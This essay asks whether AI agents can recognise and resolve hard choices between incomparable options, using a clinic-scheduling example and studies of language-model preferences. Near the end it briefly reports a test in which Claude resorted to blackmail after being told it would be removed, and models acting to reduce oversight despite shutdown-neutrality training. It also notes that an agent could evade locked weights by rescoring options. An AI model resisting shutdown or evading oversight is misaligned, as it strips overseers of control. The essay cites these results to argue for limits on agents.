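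The claim about completeness is the weak point. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but their prompt doesn't let a model decline to rank two outcomes. A clinic manager who found plans A and B incomparable, but always posted plan A because it resembled last year's schedule, would look perfectly decisive in such a test. If she settled every such case by a consistent rule, her choices would also contain no cycles.

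Critics have shown that a model's apparent preferences can depend on the answer options. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, its answers ranked some countries above others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. Removing the neutral option may have created that ranking, or it may have revealed a bias that the option had concealed. Neither explanation implies that the model treats the lives as incomparable, since a model that values all lives equally should also answer "No preference".

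*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison of 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy. The models could choose a value or answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When asked only which of two values mattered more, models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. In concrete dilemmas, the Llama models mostly took a side, while variants of Mistral-3-8B were neutral in nearly every case.

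Researchers also measured how well a model's stated ranking of values, drawn from its answers to abstract questions, matched the ranking implied by its choices in dilemmas. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. For Llama-3.1-405B, the score rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could answer the abstract questions neutrally but still had to take a side in the dilemmas, probably because many of its forced answers to the abstract questions had been arbitrary. When models could be neutral in both settings, the score fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few decisive answers were left to rank.

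These neutral answers aren't reports of incomparability. "Depends" is the right answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy if the question doesn't specify whose privacy is at stake. "Equal Preference" is the closest option for a model that ranks neither value above the other, whether or not it would treat them as tied. Mahajan and colleagues show that forced choice hides a lack of preference, but their answer options don't distinguish the causes of that lack.

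### Several orderings in one model

Repeated questions can reveal a lack of a single ranking even when every answer is a forced choice. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested a principle called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, it should choose x over z at least as often as the higher of those two rates:

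p(x, z) ≥ max(p(x, y), p(y, z))

Any agent obeys this principle if it chooses by giving each option a single score plus random noise that follows the same distribution for every option. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared every pair in four wordings and both orders. Nearly all the models' results violated the principle by more than such noise could explain. The inconsistencies remained when the researchers analyzed each combination of wording and order separately.

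Suppose that, in the small improvement test, a model picks at random between plans A and B but always chooses A+, a slightly better version of A, over A. The principle then requires it to choose A+ over B every time. If it still picks between A+ and B at random, it breaks the principle. An agent with this kind of gap in its preferences would therefore fail the test that these models failed.

But agents can violate this principle for other reasons. Mazeika and colleagues' model gives each outcome its own variance, which alone can cause a violation. If three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 10, 0.1 and 0.1, the second almost always beats the third, but the first beats the third only 58% of the time. A cycle is harder to explain this way, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to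 sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model contains several consistent orderings and draws on one of them for each answer. Their statistical model also allows for a share α of answers that are fair coin tosses. Within one ordering, the probability of choosing item i over item j is

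p = α/2 + (1 − α) × σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

where θ is an item's score in that ordering and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The table gives the effective number of orderings for two of the tasks, which is 1 when a single ordering has all the weight.

| | Whom to sacrifice | Which city is larger |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
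| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | not tested |

The highest figures are doubtful, because in simulations the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. The fit for Qwen 2.5 on the moral task was also poor.

The proposal closely resembles Hájek and Rabinowicz's jury of permissible orderings. Suppose a model contains two orderings, one that gives patients treated a weight of 0.4 and one that gives them 0.6, and uses each half the time. It will choose plan A over plan B in half its answers, and plan A+ over plan B in half, but plan A+ over plan A every time. An agent that found plans A and B incomparable might behave this way if it had to pick. Wang's proposed ensemble, however, reports that the choice is hard when its orderings disagree.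 The language model answers from one ordering, so a user who asks once sees no sign of the other.

The results for cities make it harder to interpret these orderings as permissible weightings. Cities have one correct order by size, so several orderings can only reflect imperfect knowledge, perhaps because different cues suggest different answers. OLMo 3 has about twice as many orderings for city size as for whom to sacrifice. The multiple orderings in the moral answers could have a similar cause.

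Many researchers still start from a single utility function. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one such function to value every option in a battery of economic tests, and treats departures from it as noise and random lapses. Wang objects to this assumption because it rules out incomparability before the experiment starts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one utility function, with money as the common unit, can fit a model's answers to different kinds of question. The answers were not consistent with one another. Such inconsistency is weak evidence of incomparability in models, as it is in people.

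### What written principles leave open

Some of a model's inconsistency may come from its training. Developers commonly have people or other models compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict these judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Many also write principles for judging the answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies how much such principles leave to the discretion of whoever makes the comparison.

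One study took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and pairs of answers that people had compared in two public datasets. GPT-4o judged which answer, if either, each principle favoured. The principles were in consensus if all those with a preference favoured the same answer, in conflict if two favoured different answers, and indifferent if none favoured either. Conflicts occurred in 15% to 20% of the pairs.

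Even when the principles agreed, the human judges went against them in 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrariness, but some of it may be GPT-4o's mistakes about what the principles favour. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that many of these cases are better described as people misreading or ignoring the principles. When GPT-4o made the comparisons itself, it went against the principles' consensus less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because it had also supplied that consensus.

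Where principles conflicted, Buyl and colleagues ranked them by how often each one prevailed. They compared two judges' rankings by the share of pairs of principles that the judges put in opposite orders. Unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs. On the first dataset, reward models trained on the human judgements differed from the human ranking on 14.3% and 20.5% of pairs. A Llama-3 8B model differed from the human ranking on 69.0% of pairs before it was trained with such a reward model and on 71.2% afterwards. The reward models had learned roughly how people settle conflicts, but training with them did not bring the language model's ranking closer to the human one.

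Wang points out that a conflict between principles isn't the same as incomparability, as the clinic's easy choice between plans A and C shows. The ranking counts how often a principle wins but not how much was at stake, so a principle may rank first because it matters more or because the answers in the dataset differed more on it.

According to Anthropic's description of its constitution for Claude, quoted by Buyl and colleagues, the model drew one principle each time it compared two answers in training and applied only that one. It therefore applied each principle many times but never had to weigh them all together. Suppose a developer trained a scheduling agent this way, drawing the clinic's two objectives equally often. Plans A and B would each win half their comparisons, and so would plans A+ and B, but plan A+ would beat plan A whenever the objective drawn was patients treated. A reward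 model would have to give all three plans the same score to match the first two results, but score plan A+ above plan A to match the third. It can't do both, so it would learn a compromise and lose the information that plans A and B were hard to rank.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts within the version then in force. From a list of 3,307 values, they had models write more than 300,000 requests that each forced a trade-off between two values. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. One of the twelve, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote the rubrics that the researchers used to score, from 0 to 6, how strongly each answer favoured each value. In more than 70,000 cases, the answers diverged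 substantially across most of the models.

Three models then judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. All five answers failed on 0.7% of the requests where the five models largely agreed, and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules themselves may be at fault. One principle required models to assume that users have good intentions, while others restricted risky information. When a request had both a legitimate use and a risk that the document didn't list, helping would violate the restrictions and refusing would violate the assumption of good intentions. The document didn't clearly rank the principles for such requests or give the model a way to satisfy both.

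The models acting as judges agreed only moderately with each other. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided one. OpenAI's o3 rated the answer acceptable because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it inaccurate because it left out established theories. The two judges interpreted the principle of accuracy differently, which is a separate problem from deciding how much weight to give it.

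In other cases, very different answers all complied with the document. In the example that Zhang and colleagues give, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. Those answers were plainly better, and the document wasn't detailed enough to rank them higher, so the example doesn't fit Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of permissible orderings. Disagreement between models is also different from incomparability within one, since each model could have a definite ranking of its own. The models tended to put different values first: ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini models, and efficiency for the OpenAI models and Grok. A clinic that leaves a trade-off to its agent may therefore get an answer that depends on which company built the model.

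### Recognising that a ranking is missing

An agent that acts for a manager also has to notice when her instructions don't rank two plans. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested this skill in GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B. Each model was given someone's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer.

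Suppose someone ranks four items a, b, c and d, from best to worst. The ranking doesn't reveal whether this person would prefer a and d together or b and c together, because the first bundle contains both the best item and the worst. The models should have said so, but in almost every case all four chose the bundle with the best single item, usually without mentioning that they were making an assumption. They did this even when that bundle had only one item and the other had 20.

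The models made different mistakes when given a partial list of comparisons and asked whether one item ranked above another. Claude and Gemini often gave a definite answer when the comparisons didn't support one. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often called two items incomparable when a longer chain of comparisons connected them. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an option helped Gemini, but led Claude to choose it even when the comparisons determined the answer.

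Hosseini and colleagues tested models' reasoning about another person's preferences, and the ranking was missing because information was missing. Their results show that whether a model says two options can't be ranked isn't reliable evidence of whether they can be. The results don't show whether the models have gaps in their own preferences.

### How a small improvement test would work

No one seems to have run the small improvement test directly on a language model's choices, though it wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could describe plans A and B to a model, state that the forecasts are certain, and ask which schedule the clinic should post. In separate conversations, they would ask the same model to choose between A+ and B, and between A+ and A. They would repeat each question in both orders and several wordings, and do the same for many pairs of options from other fields. About 200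 independent answers to a question would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share favoring one plan.

If a model without a preference picks evenly, the results should look like this:

| How the model treats plans A and B | Picks A over B | Picks A+ over B | Picks A+ over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prefers A | Nearly always | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| They are equally good | Half the time | Nearly always | Nearly always |
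| They are incomparable | Half the time | About half the time | Nearly always |
| It is very unsure which is better | Half the time | About half the time | Nearly always |
| It overlooks the improvement | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time |

The researchers could then keep improving plan A until the model always chose it over plan B. If the model behaved as though the weight on patients treated could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, this would happen once plan A's score passed 8.5. The score at which the model's choices became consistent would indicate how wide a range of weights they reflected.

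Wang argues that choices alone can't distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty. He overstates the case on equality, because the second and third rows of the table differ. But telling the two apart this way requires assuming that a model with no preference picks evenly between the plans. If it always took plan B, its choices would look the same as those of a model with a modest preference for plan B.

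He is right about uncertainty, since the third and fourth rows are identical. The researchers could offer the model more information, such as a report on how much the clinic's patients value equal access. An uncertain model should request the report and settle on a plan after reading it. But a model trained to be cautious may request information about everything, and a report that changed its choice might have given it a new reason instead of resolving its uncertainty.

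Asking the model directly would help only a little, because language models learn from text written by people and may label a choice as hard because people usually do. Wang thinks a model could in theory learn to predict these labels accurately, but doubts that researchers could collect good enough data to train it. Even then, the model would be predicting what people say rather than comparing the options. Whether plans A and B really are incomparable depends on which weights are reasonable for a clinic, and a model's answers cannot establish that.

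The clinic can use such a test without resolving any of this. If the agent's recommendation changes with the wording or order of the plans, the manager shouldn't treat one confident answer as a ranking. She could have the agent answer several times in both orders and examine the plans herself when the answers differ. She should still check some of the unanimous recommendations, since an agent can give the same answer every time merely from a fixed habit of picking.

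## Whether an AI may settle the trade-off itself

A clinic still needs a schedule even if its agent can't rank plans A and B. Whether the manager should let the agent choose depends on three questions that are easy to confuse. Can an AI create a reason for one plan, as Chang thinks people can? May it settle a trade-off when other people have to live with the result? Can patients hold anyone to account for the schedule? The answer to one question may be yes while the answer to another is no. For example, a lottery drum can't create reasons, but officials may use one to choose jurors, and people know whom to blame if somebody rigs the draw.

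### What resolving takes

Changing one line of code can give an agent a preference between the plans. The clinic's agent compares them using weights from 0.4 to 0.6 on patients treated, and finds that plan B leads at the low end and plan A at the high end. If it drops every weight below 0.5, plan A leads at all the remaining weights, so the choice is no longer hard. If it keeps only the weights from 0.4 to 0.42, plan B leads throughout.

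Wang grants that an agent can easily get an answer this way, by randomising, or by going back to a single weighted sum. He wouldn't count any of these as resolving a hard choice, because he requires the new preference to come from deliberation that changes the agent. If Sartre's student decided to join the Free French through deliberation, he would remake himself in the process, and Wang believes this would give his decision a significance that a coin toss lacks.

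Whether narrowing the weights could count as resolving depends on how the agent narrows them. An agent that narrows them at random is in effect tossing a coin, and one that always keeps the upper half is following its designer's decision. A more interesting agent would consider what the clinic is for, conclude that patient numbers matter more there than it had allowed, and narrow the range accordingly. An engineer could test whether changing that reasoning changes the weights, and whether the new range also governs later decisions, such as opening hours. An agent that passed both tests would fit much of Wang's description, though the tests couldn't show whether it cares about anything.

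### Wang's resolution problem

Wang argues that AI agents can't yet settle such trade-offs themselves. He calls this the resolution problem, and thinks it will probably remain even if engineers teach agents to recognise hard choices. People can moderate their desires, reconsider their ends and reorder their priorities, but no known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives in a comparable way. Some systems do modify their own reward models to a limited extent, for instance through meta-reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to learn. But these changes follow higher-level rules that people designed for their own purposes. When people revise their own objectives, Wang says, they usually serve no higher authority, "at least according to a naturalistic world-view".

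That qualification exposes a weakness in the premise, because having a designer with a purpose doesn't seem to rule out resolving a trade-off. If God turned out to have designed human minds for a purpose, Sartre's student would still have to decide between staying with his mother and going to war, and it is hard to believe he could no longer do so by thinking. People also owe their capacity to deliberate to genes and an upbringing they didn't choose, and some parents raise a child with a particular career in mind.

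Being under someone's authority doesn't disqualify an AI from settling the trade-off either. The clinic's manager answers to a board and works for the clinic's ends, yet she can resolve the choice between plans A and B. Wang himself says that an agent needs to moderate its objectives only within certain boundaries to resolve a hard choice. If so, an AI can't be disqualified merely because people set those boundaries.

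The remaining claim is about present systems. Relying on expert opinion, Wang takes it as fact that they lack autonomy, but says it is too early to conclude that AI agents could never be as autonomous as people. Even this narrower claim needs care, because a language-model agent with permission to edit the clinic's settings could already write a page about fairness and patient numbers and then change the weights in those settings. It is unclear how far the page would have caused the change, and Wang is right that such processes are hard to interpret.

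In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) sets a more practical test. A system has free will in a useful, pragmatic sense if we have to view it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls its actions. The test doesn't depend on who wrote the learning rules. But an agent could pass the test and still be unable to make anything a reason by choosing it.

### Whether a machine can create a reason

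Laitinen and Sahlgren argue in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that robots cannot create reasons that settle a hard choice. People can create such reasons by making promises, signing contracts and adopting policies. A robot may end up doing one thing rather than another, but its choice doesn't create reasons in this way, because it has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy for others to respect.

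Their examples suggest that authority matters here as well as will. A meeting can make a binding decision because its members have the standing to make it. The clinic could give its agent similar standing by announcing that whatever schedule the agent posts is final. Staff would then have a reason to follow plan A once the agent posted it. But the agent would only have triggered that reason, and its source would be the clinic's decision, just as a jury summons gets its force from the law and not from the random draw that selects the juror.

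Designers might try to supply the commitment themselves. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that a robot programmed always to choose plan A over plan B doesn't recognise the choice as hard, and that it will soon meet a pair the instruction doesn't cover, such as plan A and an improved plan B. This can happen in the clinic example even after the agent has narrowed its weights to between 0.5 and 0.6. A version of plan B that scores 7.5 for access beats plan A by 5.75 to 5.5 at a weight of 0.5, but loses by 5.4 to 6.0 at 0.6. Laitinen and Sahlgren think commitments can create new hard cases of this sort. Narrowing the weights leaves some hard choices unresolved but can't create new ones, because any pair whose ranking changes within the narrower range also changes within the wider one.

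They also doubt that designers have the right to commit for others. Someone who builds a faulty voting machine has power over an election but no right to cast the citizens' votes, and nobody can make a meeting's decisions before it is held. Users have a better claim, but they would have to make the commitment when the choice arises. A delivery robot could stop and phone its user, though it would then no longer be fully autonomous. This objection seems too strict about policies set in advance. The clinic's board could vote in January to put equal access first all year, and a designer who encoded the vote would not be usurping anyone's power.

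Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, treat the ability to break a tie by willing a reason as one mark of agency. They examine how classifiers, programs that sort things into categories, handle ties. Many classifiers contain several neural networks that vote. If the votes split evenly over whether a photo shows a dog or a cat, the program has several ways to break the tie that don't involve willing a reason: it may choose the animal that was more common in its training images, compare the networks' average confidence, favour the network with the lowest index number, or draw a random number.

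A classifier's tie between "dog" and "cat" is a poor test, because the animal is one or the other and the tie reflects ignorance. Swanepoel and Corks also describe the human case as one of equal reasons, whereas Chang thinks people create reasons when options are on a par. A classifier's lack of a will is also weak evidence about an agent that can deliberate in words. Swanepoel and Corks's deeper argument, which draws on the philosopher David Velleman, is that choosing a subjective reason requires a sense of self, which they think machines lack. If they are right, no method of breaking ties could make up for that lack, and the survey of methods adds little.

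In a 2025 talk described in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang granted that a machine can predict how a person would commit, but said it can't replace the commitment. If the manager hasn't committed to equal access, an agent that posts plan B because she would have done so acts on a reason that doesn't exist yet. Patients would see the same schedule either way, but the manager would lose her part in deciding what the clinic stands for. That loss would matter a great deal in choosing a career or a partner, but less in setting a weekly timetable.

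### Handing hard choices back to people

Some technologists would forbid machines to make any choices for people. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, doubts that any government could enforce this worldwide, and points out that algorithms already decide who qualifies for a mortgage. People already take part at certain points, such as when they launch an autonomous weapon, abort a strike, or answer questions from a learning program whose reward function is uncertain. Rather than ban such machines, Chang would redesign them to recognise when options are on a par and bring in a person then. In a passage that Wang quotes, she writes that "in hard choices, a machine should halt its processing and await human input".

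According to Chang, the way the options relate always permits a machine to flip a coin under uncertainty, strict incomparability or vagueness, but never in a hard choice. Saving time is a separate reason for flipping a coin, so a car that can't stop to ask may still have good reason to pick arbitrarily.

Wang argues against both Chang and Goodman that no current machine responds to reasons. He imagines a driver and a self-driving program that both refuse to save a little time at a 50% risk of killing a pedestrian. The driver responds to a reason, while the program only ranks one option above the other. This objection supports Chang's view that a machine can't commit, but it doesn't count against asking a machine to flag a choice, since a machine can do that without responding to reasons.

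Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Chang's attempt to build such a system with the roboticist Nick Hawes and others. In recruitment, the software would flag a hard choice between two candidates and have the hiring committee say which values matter most. The committee's answer would help decide the case and shape the algorithm for later ones. The team is also prototyping an app to help people work through the values at stake in a personal choice and identify commitments that could resolve it. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it can show at most that the idea works on a small scale. Goodman leads a separate, early-stage project on algorithms to help senior military commanders recognise hard choices in war games and in the field.

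Shaping the algorithm in this way needs a safeguard. Suppose the clinic's manager commits to equal access one week, and the software stores this by narrowing its range of weights to between 0.4 and 0.42. The next week plan B wins at every weight in that range, so the software doesn't flag the choice as hard and nobody asks her again, even though on Chang's account she could have withdrawn her commitment at any time. The software should therefore let stored commitments lapse, or keep the original range and tell her when a choice would be hard without her earlier decision.

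A flag's reliability also depends on the scores used to produce it. Cheng reports that Chang, in her 2025 talk, criticised programs that look for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff, because the programs may mark down good candidates who differ from those staff. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that value doesn't rise in proportion to quantity, since a person's tenth car is worth far less to them than the first. If the clinic's agent counted appointments when the clinic cares about how much patients benefit, it would flag the wrong pairs of plans.

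Chang doesn't think it is enough for each of a machine's choices to be permissible. In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, she compares AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of these choices need be bad, but a child who always goes along with them gives up part of her agency. The comparison fits an app that picks its user's career. It fits a clinic's scheduling agent less well, because patients never set the schedule themselves. The agent takes that decision from the manager, and the patients lose no agency.

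In a summary of his 2025 article *Apples and oranges*, McCay expects conflicts between unlike values to slow the automation of legal work but not stop it. He says an AI that couldn't resolve them rationally would be only "super-ish", not truly superintelligent. In Raz's view, people don't settle such conflicts by reason alone either. McCay also suggests a kind of Turing test for these choices. A machine passes the original test if people can't tell its answers from a person's, so a version for hard choices might reward a machine merely for hesitating where people would.

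### Committing on someone else's behalf

If the agent flags the choice and the manager commits to equal access, she has more reason to post plan B. But a will-based reason is a reason only for the person who wills it, so a patient who would have had an appointment under plan A has no more reason to accept plan B than before.

The same gap appears in an example from Swanepoel and Corks. A hiring manager has two candidates who both fit the job perfectly, and she decides to treat one candidate's membership of a debate club as a reason to hire that person. Swanepoel and Corks regard this as the fullest exercise of her agency. The other candidate may reasonably ask what the manager's regard for debating has to do with the job. If debating helps with the work, it should have counted from the start, and if it doesn't, tossing a coin would have treated the two candidates more evenly.

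The manager therefore has to justify her choice to patients in some other way. She can tell them that plan B was an acceptable schedule, that the clinic had given her the job of choosing, and that she chose without favouritism. Chang allows institutions to create reasons, so the clinic might commit to equal access. Staff would then have a reason to follow the policy, and patients would have some share in it if their representatives had helped to make it. But consultation and authority would then provide most of the justification, and they would provide as much for a policy that the same people had agreed to choose by lot.

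Trustees work under a similar limit, because they manage property for a beneficiary and must act for that person's benefit. If two investments are on a par, the trustee's own love of railways is no reason to choose the one in railways, though the beneficiary's might be. An AI agent could follow this model by finding out what the person it serves is already committed to. The model is less helpful at the clinic, where patients are committed to different things.

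Some opponents of automated judging rely on the fact that judges usually have to explain their decisions. Cox (2026) notes that human judges sometimes don't know what they ought to do, which is a reason to doubt such arguments. Incomparable options raise a similar difficulty, although facing them differs from not knowing what is right. A judge who commits to one of two permissible sentences can explain why both were permissible but not why she committed to that one, so an agent that can't explain this either is at no disadvantage. Cox also describes the "Better Decision Argument", on which people have a right only to the better decision, whether it comes from a human or a machine. In a hard choice neither outcome is better, so this argument gives no reason to prefer the judge or the machine unless one of them follows a better procedure.

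Officials settle trade-offs for thousands of people at once, and the public can question and eventually replace them. The committee that set the weight on distance in the lung transplant score decided for the whole United States, and software now applies that weight to individual patients. AI agents are well suited to applying such decisions, as long as the people with authority also decide what the agents measure. If patients get a say only when an agent flags a hard choice, it is too late for them to discuss what "equal access" means.

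### Asking, tossing a coin or resolving

According to Wang, an agent that has identified a hard choice can defer to a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve it. The last row of the table adds a fourth option, in which people settle a whole class of choices in advance.

| Policy | Speed | When much is at stake | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | Often too slow for driving or trading | Suitable if the person has time to think | The person who chooses |
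| Pick at random | Immediate | Disputed | Whoever decided to use a lottery |
| Let the agent resolve it | Depends on how long it deliberates | Risky, because the agent revises its objectives | Unclear |
| Apply a rule adopted in advance | Immediate | Suitable if people with authority adopted it | Whoever adopted the rule |

Asking a person becomes impractical when hard choices come too often. If a car planned ten times a second and found one choice in a hundred hard, it would consult its passenger every ten seconds. Wang says that handing over all such choices would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and create severe hazards, and that the same is probably true of automated trading, healthcare and military systems. A weekly clinic schedule leaves more time, but if the agent halts on Friday and the manager is ill, patients get last week's schedule or none. Deferring to the manager gives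 the choice to someone with authority, but she may toss a coin herself rather than deliberate.

Random choice is faster and uses fewer resources, and Wang adds that it may be fairer, citing Thomas Icard's *Why Be Random?* (2021). At the clinic, a fixed weight burdens the same patients every week. Random choice would spread that burden, since an agent that tosses a fair coin each week has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of posting plan A ten weeks in a row. Alternating between the plans would spread it more evenly. Laitinen and Sahlgren think it worth exploring whether a robot that can recognize hard choices could treat all the options in such a choice as good enough and flip a coin. The agent would also have to remember its earlier picks, or a series of swaps could leave it with a schedule worse than its first.

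High stakes are a reason not to randomise, but it isn't clear how strong a reason. Swanepoel and Corks reject randomising in hiring, and Wang thinks it is inappropriate for some hard choices, at least when people make them. Yet many participants in McElfresh and colleagues' kidney study asked for a coin toss. When two people have comparable claims to something that can't be divided, a lottery at least prevents anyone's sympathies from deciding who gets it.

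Wang sees one possible advantage in letting an AI resolve hard choices itself. A random draw cuts the causal link between an agent's internal state and its choice, which partly releases the agent from accountability. So if some AI agents should answer for their choices, they can answer for hard ones only by resolving them themselves. Wang calls this a big "if", since most philosophers seem to doubt that AI agents can be accountable.

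Even for people, the argument covers only part of what they answer for. A surgeon who tossed a coin to choose between two operations would still have to explain why she considered both suitable and why she used a coin. Likewise, the clinic would have to explain the range of weights and the decision to randomise. If the agent had changed the weights itself, the manager could blame the designer and the designer could blame the agent, but a fine or dismissal would not punish the software. For now, letting an AI settle the trade-off would probably weaken accountability. Patients need a record of both plans, the weight at which the plans' ranking reverses, and the name of whoever set the range, and they need someone to appeal to.

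Wang offers a framework for assessing the technology but no verdict on it. Agents that resolve hard choices might ease the blockage, untrustworthiness and unreliability problems and make AI accountability possible. But they might also increase the risk of misalignment, create security risks, and be harder to interpret. For example, a patient or supplier who learned that the agent revises its weights after deliberating could flood it with arguments for one plan. Wang also leaves open whether people should always keep some trade-offs for themselves, even if machines could make them. One reason to keep them is that citizens who help decide how a hospital rations care take some responsibility for their society, which they can't do if software decides for them.

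The gains from letting an agent resolve hard choices look smaller once we separate resolving them from recognising them. An agent that only reports hard choices, and the weights that would settle them, already eases the blockage and untrustworthiness problems. The ability to revise its own objectives would not make an agent more reliable at learning from people's recorded choices.

### When no one can be reached

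Wang thinks there would be some reason to try AI resolution in a case where neither asking a person nor picking at random was suitable. Such a case would have to be urgent and grave. For example, a flood might cut the clinic off overnight, leaving its agent to direct the available nurses. The agent could keep them in town, where they would treat more people, or send them to villages that have had no care. Nobody could contact the manager, and the agent would have to make dozens of linked decisions. Tossing a coin for each might leave both efforts half finished.

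But the agent could toss a coin once at the start to choose a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 on patients treated, and use that weight until morning. Its decisions would then be consistent and stay within the permissible range, and it could apply the same weight to options nobody had foreseen. This would do nearly as much for the patients as resolving could. The agent couldn't explain why it used one weight rather than the other, but on Chang's account people can't explain why they willed one consideration rather than another either.

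The agent should deliberate before choosing at random, because it might find a consideration that everyone had missed. But if that consideration settles the matter, the choice wasn't hard to begin with. The case for letting an AI settle hard trade-offs therefore depends on whether deliberation makes a preference more valuable, even when a machine does the deliberating and nobody benefits from it.

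### Letting agents revise their objectives

The case against letting an AI settle the trade-off is easier to make. Wang cites recent position papers, including *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025), for the view that AI must not be free to set or change its own objectives. An agent needs less freedom than this to resolve a hard choice, because it only has to adjust its objectives within limits. But Wang warns that the line between adjusting objectives within limits and changing them freely may be very fine.

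At the clinic, a programmer could let the agent choose only weights from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the agent can also revise how it scores access, it can make plan B win without changing the weights, so the programmer has to lock the scales and the definition of equal access too. Repeated narrowing is another risk, because each time the agent narrows its range, it tends to find fewer choices hard, until it uses a single weight and never consults anyone. Restoring the full range at regular intervals would prevent this.

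Such locks work for agents whose objectives are explicit numbers. Engineers can't lock a language model's objectives in the same way, yet language models come closest to deliberating. If the clinic uses one, it has to rely on permissions and on how the model behaves, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed at best. Cherwell mentions that Anthropic's model Claude resorted to blackmail after being told it would be removed, though the blackmail took place in a test with a fictional company. The language models that Cullen and colleagues first trained to be neutral about shutdown still often acted to reduce oversight, though perhaps only because they chose at random. Neither result concerns an agent settling a trade-off, but both suggest that telling a model to stay within limits isn't enough.

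The clinic can let the agent deliberate but leave the decision to the manager. The agent would examine the clinic's purposes, set out the best case for each plan and propose a narrower range, but only the manager could change the weights. If she adopted the proposal and stood behind it, the commitment and the responsibility would be hers. But she might approve whatever appeared on her screen, so the agent should present both plans without preselecting either.
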